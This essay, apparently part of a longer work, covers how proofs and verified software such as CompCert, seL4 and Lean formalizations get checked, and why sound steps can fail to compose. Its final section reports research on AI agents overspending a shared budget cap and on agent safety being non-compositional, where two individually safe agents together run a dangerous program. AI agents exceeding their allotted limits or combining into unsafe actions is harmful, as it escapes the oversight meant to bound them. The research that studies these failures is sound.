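Length explains the least about which proofs could be checked. Mochizuki's 719 pages have been in dispute for fourteen years, while Axiom needed less than a month for 43 million lines. Even for human readers, length was rarely the whole obstacle. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 95 people, nearly all journal editors, who said that refereeing a paper takes them eight to ten hours on average. If ten hours are enough for thirty pages, the 15,000 pages of the classification would take 5,000 hours, which a hundred group theorists could have done in two weeks. They would have been reading lightly, though, and each would have needed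 the articles assigned to the other ninety-nine to judge their own share.

The number of independent checkers matters a little more, but only if they work differently. Twelve referees could not certify the Kepler proof. Several independent AI reviews of an algebra paper, *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), all missed gaps in two cases. The author then asked an AI model to formalize the paper, and a day later the formalization had exposed those gaps. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes another proof that passed three AI reviews before a checking tool called OSVerify found an error that broke it.

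The next difference is whether the parts of a proof share definitions. If two exact definitions clash, a lemma can link them, as Nie's team did for the odd-order theorem, though this takes time. A clash that nobody notices is worse. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months stating the main theorems of fifty papers in Lean for *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. They found that authors often leave definitions to the conventions of their field. For example, a "solution" of a differential equation can be a function that satisfies it at every point or one that satisfies it only in an averaged sense. If one paper proves that an averaged solution exists and another assumes the stricter kind, the referees could approve both papers without noticing the mismatch.

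An author who answers questions can clear up such doubts, and twelve authors did so for Browning's team. Greiffenhagen recalls that Nick Katz, a referee of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, emailed Wiles questions that Wiles could easily answer, until one exposed the gap. Katz had missed it when he heard Wiles lecture on the proof. But Mochizuki has answered questions for years without settling the doubts about his proof, and a clear enough paper can be checked without its author's help. According to Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*, Math Inc. gave its AI system only the paper on sphere packing in 24 dimensions, and the system produced a formal proof.

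Willing readers made a bigger difference wherever people did the checking. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, whom almost nobody in number theory knew, sent the *Annals of Mathematics* a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 70 million apart. The Institute for Advanced Study (2014) recounts that mathematicians visiting the institute refereed the paper and the journal accepted it in three weeks. Zhang's work built on theorems that some of the institute's own members had proved, so expert readers were nearby and eager. But willingness can run out, as it did for the Kepler referees after four years.

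When each step of a proof is easy to check, verification no longer depends on finding willing referees. The inequalities in the 1998 Kepler proof were exact, but a referee could do little with a six-variable inequality except trust the program that had proved it. Flyspeck made each inequality checkable by a proof assistant's kernel, and the verification was completed. Readers still have to trust the software. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* described a bug that made Lean show a bogus short proof of the theorem as checked. The next version of Lean fixed it.

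Exact interfaces matter most, because easy checks depend on them. Flyspeck could add easy checks to the Kepler proof once its parts had exact statements, but nobody can use such checks to make up for inexact statements. Mochizuki's group and LANA have both been writing Lean code, but the disputed step is still open because they have not agreed on exactly what connects the two sides of the link. This ranking rests mainly on the Kepler and abc cases, since the other formal proofs had both exact interfaces and easy checks, so we can't use them to judge which mattered more.

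An exactly stated interface can still be wrong. Tao (2026), in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, describes an inequality that his project had stated in Lean with whole-number division. There 3/2 equals 1, so n^(3/2) became n. An AI system quickly proved the inequality, because the wrong version happened to be true. Even careful people often make such mistakes. After Browning's team had reviewed its fifty statements by hand, AI audits found errors in eleven of them. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 3,604 Lean statements whose maintainers had merged 511 corrections by October. An AI system called *Maestro* (2026) disproved 22 statements that other researchers had set as test problems. Most were faulty translations, but one was already wrong in the paper it came from.

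### Why a stall can mean that nobody stated the parts exactly

If part of a proof relies on a vague statement, a careful checker cannot tell whether that part follows from the statement and has to report being unable to follow the step.

Greiffenhagen found many such reports among the hundred or so he collected. Referees rarely found an outright mistake. Far more often, they asked the author to justify a step they could not follow. The author usually could, but sometimes withdrew the paper instead. Occasionally the author stayed convinced, the referee stayed unconvinced, and neither could persuade the other. One editor could not get anyone to comment on a paper, and learned at a party that this was because specialists doubted the result but had not found a mistake.

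When a reader can't follow a proof, the difficulty may lie with the reader as well as the proof, which makes such disputes hard to end. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines eighteen reports on ten proofs that OpenAI released in August 2026. It distinguishes confirmed errors from unresolved gaps, recoverable omissions and checks that did not go deep enough. For one proof, neither reviewer confirmed an error, but one asked for minor revisions and the other for major ones, because some steps were too compressed to verify. Sienicki and Sienicki record that check as incomplete rather than average the two verdicts.

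The abc dispute was in this state for years. Project LANA describes its 2025 meetings as necessary preparation for any formalization, in which members turned the controversy into statements explicit enough for Lean. The resulting equation did not settle whether the proof was correct, but mathematicians can prove or refute the equation, which they could not do with the claim that the two calculations are "tautologically equivalent".

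The review of the Kepler proof stalled for a different reason. The referees understood each inequality but had no way to check it, so a better checking method was enough to solve the problem. The disputed step in the abc proof can't be checked until someone writes down what needs to be checked.

### Errors inside the parts and omissions between them

Most of the outright errors were each inside a single part of a proof. Hales and Ferguson overlooked a collision between two balls, Walter made a false claim about a family of groups, and Wiles had a gap in one argument. Once readers found these errors, they knew what needed repair. Wiles took a year to fix his, and Axiom's agents got around Walter's within their 24 days.

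Entirely missing pieces tended to be where one part of a proof met another. Gorenstein counted the quasithin case as finished because he believed that someone else had finished it. The missing case about M₂₂ came from a wrong number in another paper. The abc dispute is about a comparison between two constructions, each with its own long description. Every part has an author and usually a referee responsible for it, but often nobody is responsible for the claim that the parts cover everything. These gaps took longer to repair, and the quasithin case went unproved for two decades.

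The algebra paper with the gaps that the AI reviews missed had both kinds of problem. The model repaired the gaps inside the two cases. Then, nine days after the formalization began, a comparison with the manuscript showed that two branches of the main theorem still relied on assumptions the paper did not make. Lean had accepted the code, and only someone who compared the formal theorem with the written one could have noticed the extra assumptions.

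### What referees read

A referee looks for the few places where a proof could fail and reads those closely. Most of Greiffenhagen's editors did not describe the line-by-line check that people usually imagine. A journal normally asks only one referee to check a paper, since a second would have to repeat the work. One mathematician, who had thought about the problem before and knew where the difficulty had to be, would open a seventy-page paper at page 37. Another, refereeing a 34-page paper, read the first part carefully and believed the second because it seemed very plausible.

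Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove surveyed thirteen editors, and only about half expected a referee to check every proof in detail. *Accepted proofs* (2023) describes the referee's duty as making a serious effort to verify the details, without guaranteeing that the paper is correct.

When a referee has little time, it makes sense to read selectively. Suppose half of a paper's errors are in the fifth of it that an expert recognizes as risky. Reading only that fifth catches up to half the errors, while reading a random fifth would catch about a fifth of them. But a second expert with the same training would pick the same pages, so both would miss the errors in the routine-looking part.

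In 1992–93 the Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky wrote a paper that became a foundation for a new theory in algebraic geometry, and from 1993 several groups studied it in seminars and used it. He discovered that a key lemma was false only in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the material while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky (2014), in *Univalent Foundations*, says that a technical argument by a trusted author that resembles correct ones "is hardly ever checked in detail". The experience was one of his reasons for turning to proof assistants.

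Later users catch much of what referees miss. According to Greiffenhagen's editors, people usually find errors when they try to apply a result, and the person who finds one is often the author. An error in a paper that nobody uses can therefore go unnoticed indefinitely.

### How often published theorems are wrong

No reliable figure exists for the share of published proofs that contain a serious error. A former editor of *Mathematical Reviews* once said, half joking, that 50% of printed papers are flawed. In 1935 Maurice Lecat listed about 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians, but a list of errors doesn't show how many papers were sound. Rivin's automated survey has much larger numbers but is not very reliable. It gives the error rate for category theory as both 0% and 6.1%. For four of the seven papers by Euler that it faulted, the program also marked its own attempt as wrong.

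Browning's fifty theorems are a small but carefully checked sample. In nine of the papers, people or AI auditors found a slip in the printed theorem or in a definition behind it. One theorem bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ, which is zero when ℓ is 1, so it needs the condition that ℓ is at least 2. Another is false for polynomials of degree 2. The other slips are similar, and experts would have read past them without harm.

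The main results held up much better than their original wording. By October 2, 2026, outside teams had submitted Lean proofs of 40 of the 50 corrected statements, so at least 80% of the statements are true. The other ten may just be harder to formalize. Theorems that are easy to state are overrepresented in the sample. The formal proofs may also differ from the printed ones, so they are stronger evidence for the theorems than for the papers' arguments.

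Errors in new AI-written papers are easier to find. OpenAI released eleven preprints on well-known problems, and OSVerify found a substantial mistake in every one that the company's own reviewers had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions still held after revision. Counts like this need confirmation, because checkers make mistakes too. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a reported error, supported by an apparent counterexample, in one of the August proofs. The reviewer had worked from text extracted automatically from a PDF, and the software had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The manuscript was correct at that point, and the reviewer withdrew the objection.

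### Why most gaps close, and some do not

The errors in these accepted proofs rarely meant that the theorem was false. One reason is that examples, special cases and related theorems have usually persuaded mathematicians that a statement is true before they have a proof, and this evidence remains when a step in the proof fails.

The rest of a proof also often needs only a weaker result than the broken lemma. Voevodsky's lemma could not be repaired, but he proved a weaker, more complicated one that was enough for every application. Repairs can still take a lot of time and work. He published the corrected argument in 2006. In an earlier case from the same field, Spencer Bloch's 1986 paper had a mistake in one paragraph, and the replacement took 30 pages and appeared only in 1993.

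The record also makes long proofs look somewhat better than they are, because people repair the theorems they want to use and forget doubtful results that nobody needs.

This makes it hard to tell how much the checking helped. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 submitted proofs contain a serious error, and 95 of those 100 theorems are true anyway. A journal that checked nothing would print five false theorems, and one whose referees caught half of the errors would print two or three. Nearly all the theorems in both journals would be true, so a scarcity of false theorems is weak evidence that referees are good at finding errors. Much of the protection against false theorems came from the authors' sense of what was likely to be true. Readers depend entirely on checking only when nobody has any other reason to believe the conclusion.

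That sense sometimes fails. *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (2026) reports an error in the physics literature about the conditions under which a model with two Higgs fields is stable. Hans Rademacher once had an argument that seemed to disprove the Riemann hypothesis. For several years, mathematicians accepted a proof of another famous conjecture, on the resolution of singularities, until someone found a mistake. Voevodsky still described that conjecture as open in 2014.

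The clearest example is a theorem that Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published around 1990, which matched a kind of object from algebra with a kind from the study of shapes. In 1998 Carlos Simpson published an argument that the theorem was false. He had a counterexample but could not say where their proof went wrong, much like the honest debaters who faced an obfuscated argument. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply.

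The matter stayed unresolved for fifteen years. Other researchers stopped using the result, but nobody challenged its authors, who both had strong reputations. Voevodsky was sure he was right until the autumn of 2013, when he confirmed the error. "The main theorem is incorrect," he said in Nautilus's *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be*, adding that the problem was more than a gap in the proof. Even then he was not certain which step had failed. On his website's *Publications* list, the warning beside the paper reads that the error "probably lies in the proof of Lemma 3.4".

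## Verified software and Ariane 5: checked parts put to work

Software falls between a mathematical proof, which only has to be right, and a plan, which has to work when somebody carries it out. Programs are written in exact languages, so people can prove theorems about them. A faulty program can mislead people, as a false theorem does, but it can also do physical damage.

Suppose a program takes a whole number n and returns n + 1, and we want to prove that the result is always larger than n. This is obvious in ordinary arithmetic, but computers often store a whole number in 16 bits, which can hold only values from −32,768 to 32,767. Adding 1 to 32,767 may then give −32,768, or stop the program with an error. A careful author would prove a narrower theorem, that the result is larger than n if n is at most 32,766.

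The condition on n is an interface, and the code that supplies n must guarantee it. We can try to prove that it does, but that proof may need a condition of its own. Eventually we reach a condition on something outside the program, such as a sensor reading, and no proof about the program can guarantee that.

Programmers call software verified if it comes with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification. Two of the best-known examples are the compiler CompCert and the operating-system kernel seL4.

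### CompCert: fifteen proofs joined end to end

A compiler translates a program from a language that people write, such as C, into instructions for a processor. A bug in the compiler can introduce errors into a correct program without warning. Xavier Leroy, a French computer scientist, set out to prevent this with a proof in Rocq, which he described in *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (2009).

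The theorem is that if CompCert translates a C program without reporting an error, the resulting code's behavior matches or improves on one that the C program allows. "Behavior" here means the program's inputs and outputs, and whether and how it ends, but not its running time or memory use.

CompCert translates a program in 15 passes, through eight intermediate languages, and each pass has its own proof. If two consecutive passes each preserve a program's behavior, the two together do as well. The interfaces are the exact definitions of the languages between the passes. According to the CompCert manual, the whole proof would fill hundreds of pages on paper, and no mathematician would be willing to check it.

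The compiler also uses some unverified helper programs, such as the one that decides which values to keep in the processor's registers. The proof does not rely on their answers being right, much as Flyspeck's proof did not rely on the correctness of the program that found certificates for its linear programs.

About 90% of the compiler's algorithms are verified. Most of the unverified ones are at the start, where CompCert simplifies the original C text, and at the end, where other programs turn its output into a file that the processor can run.

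### seL4 and what its proof takes for granted

seL4 is a very small kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Its developers used Isabelle to prove that its C code does exactly what an abstract specification describes. According to seL4's website, this rules out common classes of errors, including buffer overflows and memory leaks. Other theorems cover security, such as whether one program can read another's secrets.

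The proof in the original paper, *seL4*, depended on the compiler being correct. Gernot Heiser, seL4's lead designer, argued that combining the kernel with CompCert, a verified C compiler, would leave a hole in the proof even though both are verified, because the two projects use different logics and might disagree about what some C programs mean. The developers instead built a tool that proves, for some types of processor, that the compiled binary matches the C code.

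The developers list their remaining assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, did the same for CompCert. The main ones are:

| | CompCert | seL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The processor matches CompCert's formal description of its instructions | The processor works as modeled, and the kernel manages its caches and address tables correctly |
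| Compiler and tools | Rocq, the software that turns Rocq code into a running program, the assembler and the linker | Isabelle and the other proof tools, plus the compiler where no binary proof exists |
| Code outside the proof | The first simplifications of the C text and the printing of instructions | About 340 lines of ARM assembly and 1,200 lines of startup code |
| Environment | Requests for memory always succeed, and functions from other compilers follow the same conventions | No device overwrites the kernel's memory directly |
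| Outside the theorem | Running time and memory use | Leaks of secrets through timing |

Some of these assumptions are false, and the people who made them know it. One is that memory is unlimited, but on real computers requests for memory sometimes fail. Under this assumption, CompCert could in theory delete a programmer's check for a failed request, although Monniaux and Boulmé know of no part of the compiler that does.

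Users can also lose the guarantee without noticing. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 is not enough to have a verified kernel, because the proofs cover only some configurations. Even with a covered configuration, someone still has to design and start up the rest of the system properly.

### Random programs against eleven compilers

Researchers at the University of Utah spent three years looking for bugs in C compilers, including CompCert. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes their tool, Csmith, which generates random C programs. The team compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the majority, that compiler probably had a bug.

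This works only if each test program has a single correct output. The C standard lists 191 situations in which a compiler may do anything and 52 in which it may choose between options, so Csmith had to generate programs whose output did not depend on any of them. The voting could also have failed if several compilers had made the same mistake, but the team never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output.

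The team reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The commercial ones did both within a few hours of testing.

CompCert's bugs were in different places from the other compilers'. Six were in the unverified code that first processes the C text. One affected a program that tested whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1. The result should have been true, but CompCert's translation made it false. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover more of this early stage.

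Two others came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432 in a 16-bit field whose minimum is −32,768. The formal description omitted this limit, so the proof was valid only for a processor without it. The developers had expected the assembler, the next program in the chain, to reject out-of-range numbers, and it did.

By early 2011, Yang and colleagues could no longer find any mistranslations in the development version of CompCert with Csmith, despite using about six years of processor time. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in its middle part, which rearranges programs to make them faster, but they found none in CompCert's, which is verified. Csmith could not yet generate programs that used strings, recursion or floating-point numbers, so the tests did not cover those features.

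Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed the bugs found in CompCert and two of its offshoots by 2022. Again, none were in the verified parts. Most were in the final step, which expands instructions and prints them as text. In a version for the KVX processor, the code printed "and" where it should have printed "nand", an instruction that returns the opposite result. The compiler rarely used that instruction, so ordinary use had not revealed the mistake.

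A subtler group of bugs concerned registers, the processor's small stores for values in current use. CompCert's formal descriptions of several instructions omitted a register that the instruction overwrites. This seems not to have broken any compiled program, because CompCert happened not to keep anything important there. But a developer could have added a common optimization that relied on the register, proved it correct and ended up with a compiler that mistranslated programs. The new proof would have been valid, and the error would have been in an interface that nobody had reason to recheck.

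### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several computers, and the copies have to stay consistent even when machines crash or messages go missing. The rules the computers follow, called protocols, are notoriously hard to program correctly. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar.

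The team spent more than eight months searching for protocol bugs. They read the code and specifications, and checked whether these systems had bugs known from other systems. They also wrote a tool that duplicated and reordered network messages and made disk operations fail.

They found 16 bugs but none in the protocols:

- Eleven were in the shim layer, the thin unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk.
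- Three were in the verification tools.
- Two were in specifications.

Nine of the eleven shim bugs could make a server crash or hang. Others lost or corrupted data. Verdi, for example, saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events, but deleted the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps could lose the data. Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. If an old update arrived a second time, it could overwrite a newer value.

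The researchers counted one crash as a shim bug even though it occurred in code generated from a verified function. The function listed the entries that a lagging computer had missed. If the computer was more than 500,000 requests behind, making the list used up the stack memory. The function's logic was correct, but the proof did not cover its memory use.

IronFleet's specification did not require a server to carry out each request exactly once. The program did so anyway, until the researchers changed seven lines to switch off its handling of duplicates. The altered program still passed verification, much as a Lean proof can pass even if its theorem does not match the one in the paper. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they understood the guarantee differently. But applications usually expect such systems to ignore duplicates,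 and might give wrong results if they don't.

The worst tool bug made every program look correct. IronFleet's build tool read only the first message in the verifier's output, so it missed a later message that the prover had crashed. It then reported success, even for a program containing a plainly false claim. This was a real danger because the copy of the prover that came with IronFleet did crash on startup.

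For comparison, the team sampled 555 bug reports from one year for four widely used distributed systems without proofs. Twelve were protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. Fonseca and colleagues caution against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems had many more features and users. They also built a testing kit that targets the boundaries of the verified code and detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

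### AI systems as bug hunters

AI systems can now repeat this kind of search cheaply. In 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file-compression program, and proved it correct in Lean. One main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than about a gigabyte returns the original.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes a weekend in April during which a Claude agent attacked a program verified in Lean. The theorems and documentation were removed first, in case the agent gave up too early on learning that the code was verified. The agent ran more than 105 million tests with random and deliberately malformed inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere.

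One bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. This sum wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴, so if n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime reserved only 23 bytes, and the program could then write far more than that. A malformed 156-byte file could trigger this. The other bug was in the code that reads archive files, which the agents had never verified. If the size recorded in a file was several exabytes, the program tried to reserve that much memory and crashed.

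A dispute over a cryptographic library called libcrux may be an exception to the pattern. In February 2026 its developer, Cryspen, wrote that nobody had found a bug in its verified code. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reported three in response. Two were in the specification of ML-KEM, a method for exchanging secret keys. The other was in a correctness proof that Cryspen's documentation described as complete. An error there would be more serious, since users are supposed to be able to rely on the proof. But this account comes from one side of a bitter argument.

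AI systems can also look for bugs in unverified software by examining it in parts. *FM-Agent* (2026) tests a system in which language models judge code using Hoare-style reasoning, which works out what must be true after each step from what was true before it. The system found 339 bugs in a compiler called CCC, compared with 57 when the models had the same kind of specification but were only asked whether the code met it. Local reasoning therefore helped a great deal, though it gives less assurance than a formal proof. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that formal verification of the company's blockchain software exposed bugs that a review by Claude Opus 4.8 had missed.

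### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on June 4, 1996, and broke up about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. The cause was software that had worked well on its predecessor, Ariane 4. Nobody had formally proved the software correct, but engineers had argued that a certain number in it could never become too large. This account comes from the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

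The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, one active and one backup, to measure its orientation and movement. They had identical hardware and software, and their design was almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

Part of the software aligned the unit's sensors before launch. It had no use after liftoff, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. The extra running time dated from earlier Ariane rockets, where it allowed a countdown to restart quickly after a late interruption, and it had been used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need this feature, but the project kept it, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked.

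While it ran, this part calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. The software converted this value into a 16-bit whole number, which can be no larger than 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow in conversions like this one. To keep the computer's workload below 80%, they protected four but not the other three, which included horizontal bias. They reasoned that those three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

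On Ariane 4, horizontal bias never came near the limit in the first 40 seconds. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast. About 30 seconds after lift-off, this led to a rapid chain of failures:

1. The value overflowed in the backup unit, which shut itself down, as its specification required after any such error.
2. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit did the same.
3. The active unit sent out diagnostic information, which the rocket's main computer treated as flight data.
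4. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened.
5. The rocket turned sharply against the airflow, began to break up and triggered its self-destruct system.

The backup was useless because it ran the same software on the same flight. The engineers had planned for random hardware faults, which rarely affect two units at once. Voting worked in the compiler tests because different teams had written the compilers.

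### Why the checks on Ariane 5 passed

Engineers tested the reference unit rigorously, including in conditions beyond those they expected on Ariane 5. But no test covered the new rocket's flight path, because the project partners had agreed to leave that path out of the unit's specification. The supplier built the unit to that specification.

The engineers had originally planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because they considered the units fully tested already. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted their arguments as technically valid, but pointed out that a simulation of the whole system should also show whether the parts work together in their new application. Including the real units could have revealed the failure before the launch.

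Reviewers had little chance of noticing the assumption about horizontal bias, because the code did not explain why three variables were unprotected and the reasoning was hard to find in the large amount of documentation. The board also found that the original engineers had not fully analyzed what values horizontal bias might take after lift-off. Nobody had written down exactly which facts about Ariane 4 made the software safe on that rocket.

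A formal proof could have helped, because proving that the conversion never overflows requires assuming a limit on horizontal bias and then showing that the rocket's flight path stays within it. That second step would have failed for Ariane 5's flight path. But if the partners had still left the flight path out of the specification, they could have verified the unit under Ariane 4's limit and launched it on Ariane 5 with the proof still valid.

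The board recommended that the project identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values that equipment supplies, and include flight-path data in specifications and tests. It also asked reviewers to consider the substance of an argument instead of only confirming that a check was done.

### How strong the evidence is

Researchers found bugs in the parts the proofs did not cover, as expected, because a correct proof rules out bugs in the parts it covers. The more useful finding is that the verified parts held up under long searches that quickly found errors in comparable software.

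The evidence is strongest for CompCert. Yang and colleagues used the same tool on eleven compilers, and Monniaux and Boulmé agree with their result in a later review. People on the CompCert project also wrote its unverified parts, and those contained bugs. The developers' care alone therefore doesn't explain the difference, although some of the unverified code may have been unusually tedious to get right.

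The evidence from distributed systems is weaker, since it comes from three research prototypes and one team of bug hunters, who could have missed some errors. The lean-zip test lasted one weekend and mainly targeted crashes and memory errors, so it could easily have missed other mistakes. Ariane 5 shows how an argument can stop applying when people reuse a part in new conditions, but it is only one accident, and its software was never verified, so it is not evidence of how well proofs work.

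CompCert and seL4 also depend on unusually stable conditions. The C language and processor instruction sets have written standards that change slowly, so an assumption that holds this year will probably hold next year. The Ariane 4 software depended on assumptions about the rocket's flight path, which no longer held when engineers reused the software on the more powerful Ariane 5.

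## Why sound steps add up in a proof and may not in a plan

A plan can fail much as Ariane 5 did even if nobody reuses anything, because carrying out one step may change the conditions people assumed when they approved another.

Suppose a hospital's emergency generator has 500 kW to spare, and three teams want to add a scanner suite, a laboratory and a cooling system that each draw 200 kW. Each team checks its own equipment against the spare capacity and correctly reports that it fits. In the next power cut, the new equipment draws 600 kW and the generator overloads.

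### What an added step can cancel

A proved lemma stays proved because ordinary logic is monotonic. If a conclusion follows from a set of premises, it still follows when more premises are added.

The teams' reasoning was just as sound. Each team showed that its 200 kW fits if 500 kW is spare when its equipment goes on, and that is still true after the overload. But the plan works only if enough power is spare when each team connects, and each connection reduces the amount. The first leaves 300 kW spare and the second leaves 100 kW, so the 500 kW that the last team assumed is no longer there, and its equipment does not fit. This is interference, in which one action changes the conditions that the approval of another relied on.

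An author can also use a premise as often as necessary. The proof that no fraction squares to 2 uses Lemma 1 twice, which doesn't weaken the lemma. The three teams treated the spare 500 kW as if it could be reused like a lemma, but the generator can supply each kilowatt only once.

Checking the teams in pairs would not have helped, because any two additions come to 400 kW, which fits. Xia, Wu and Park (2026) make the same point about software in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, where they note that a full set of changes may fail even when every pair works. Testing every group soon becomes impractical, since 20 actions form more than a million groups.

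### Giving each team a limit

The hospital's engineer could instead limit each team to 160 kW. Each team then only has to check that its own equipment stays within 160 kW, and nothing the other teams do can make that check wrong. Somebody also has to check the composition rule once, which here means confirming that the three limits total no more than 500 kW (3 × 160 = 480).

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) applies the same rule to AI agents that delegate work to other agents. The budgets an agent hands out must add up to no more than its own. The paper cites one team's system that had no such limits, where two agents got stuck asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill.

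The limits rule out some good plans. If two teams needed 200 kW and the third only 50, the total of 450 kW would fit, but the engineer's rule would reject the two larger loads. The teams could avoid this by taking turns, with each team checking the meter and connecting before the next one checks. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) made a similar comparison with AI agents that shared a spending cap. Without coordination, the agents overspent in all 30 runs. Under each of three more careful designs, including an ordinary counter that only one agent could use at a time, they never overspent in 30 runs.

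Limits also fail if somebody hands out the same share twice. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe a coordinator that may make two payments and allots one each to workers A and B. B pays. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost, so the coordinator assumes that A has failed and gives A's share to B. B pays again, and then A's payment goes through. The allotments never added up to more than two, but there were three payments. Zhu and Wang's remedy is to keep a share reserved until somebody knows whether it was used. In the hospital, a scanner that trips off might restart by itself, so the engineer should not give its 160 kW to another team.

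### Who knew that the generator was the only thing shared?

The engineer set the 160 kW limits to protect the generator because it was the shared resource that came to mind, but the teams also share its fuel. Suppose the hospital already draws 500 kW, has fuel for 48 hours at that load and must always have enough for 30 hours. If fuel use rises in proportion to the load, one team's extra 160 kW cuts the 48 hours to about 36, so each team passes its own check. With all three additions, the fuel lasts about 24 hours, which is less than the required 30.

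The engineer could also set a fuel limit, but only after thinking of fuel. The teams may also depend on the same switchboard, the same technician and the same road for deliveries. The claim that they share nothing else is about the whole hospital, and no team's check covers it.

Actions can also interfere by making something possible, without using anything up. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a minimal example with two AI agents. One only ever sends a certain number. The other runs a dangerous program if it receives that number, and otherwise does nothing. Each is safe alone on every input, but together they run the program. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that pool their abilities, as when one person has the key to a vault and another knows its code. A chart of which single ability leads to which other would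 not show the danger, because the vault opens only to someone with both.

In monotonic logic, adding premises never cancels a conclusion, but it can cancel the claim that something does *not* follow. For example, r does not follow from p alone or from "if p then r" alone, but it follows from the two together. To approve an agent as safe is to claim that no harm follows from what it does, so monotonicity doesn't guarantee that a correct approval will still hold once a second agent is added.

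Sometimes the thing that two steps both depend on doesn't exist yet when people make their checks. Xia and colleagues describe two programmers working on a service that looks up prices in a database. One adds a cache, which stores recent prices for quick access, and makes the existing update function clear any price that changes. The other, who has not seen the cache, adds a function that updates many prices in the database at once. Both changes pass their tests and merge without conflict. But after the new function lowers a price from 100 to 80, the service still returns 100. The first programmer's change created the rule that every update must clear the cache, so the second programmer could not have listed that rule as shared.

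It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Xia and colleagues had AI models redo 417 pairs of changes that human reviewers had already accepted into Django, a web framework. They found interference in only one of 834 runs, perhaps because the reviewers had already dealt with the conflicts. When they built tasks in which one change altered code that the other relied on, 97% of runs failed. A short message describing the other change fixed 82% of the runs.

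### The frame rule

Computer scientists know exactly when it is safe to reason about one action and ignore the rest, at least for actions inside a computer. They write {p} c {q} to mean that if p is true before the command c runs, then q is true afterwards. It would be convenient if any unrelated fact r always survived:

from {p} c {q}, infer {p and r} c {q and r}.

Reynolds, in *Separation Logic*, shows how a step can change something it never mentions. In one example, a memory cell called y holds 3, and a command stores 4 in a cell called x. The command never mentions y, but if x and y are two names for the same cell, y now holds 4. Similarly, one drawing of a hospital's wiring might label a cable "feeder 2" while another labels the same cable "intensive care". A team could check everything it knew about feeder 2, switch it off and cut the power to intensive care.

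Reynolds and others solved this with a stronger kind of "and". The statement p ∗ q means that memory splits into two parts with no cell in common, with p true of one part and q true of the other. The frame rule, which Reynolds credits to Peter O'Hearn, is

from {p} c {q}, infer {p ∗ r} c {q ∗ r},

provided that c doesn't change any variable that r mentions. The reason it works is short. If p ∗ r is true, one part of memory satisfies p and a separate part satisfies r. Since {p} c {q} is true, c can run using only the cells in its own part, and it makes q true there. It never touches the other part, so r is still true.

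Kilowatts behave like memory cells in this respect. If 500 kW is spare, "200 kW is spare and 200 kW is spare and 200 kW is spare" is true, because it repeats one true statement. If ∗ replaces "and", it is false, because the three shares must then be separate and total 600 kW. Three shares of 160 kW can be joined by ∗, with 20 kW left over. Reynolds notes that in this logic p does not imply p ∗ p, so nobody can count a resource twice.

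The stronger "and" also saves writing. Without it, a programmer has to state that each pair of data structures doesn't overlap, which takes 45 statements for ten structures. In a later article, also titled *Separation Logic*, O'Hearn explains that the frame rule lets people confine a proof to a component's footprint, the resources that the component uses.

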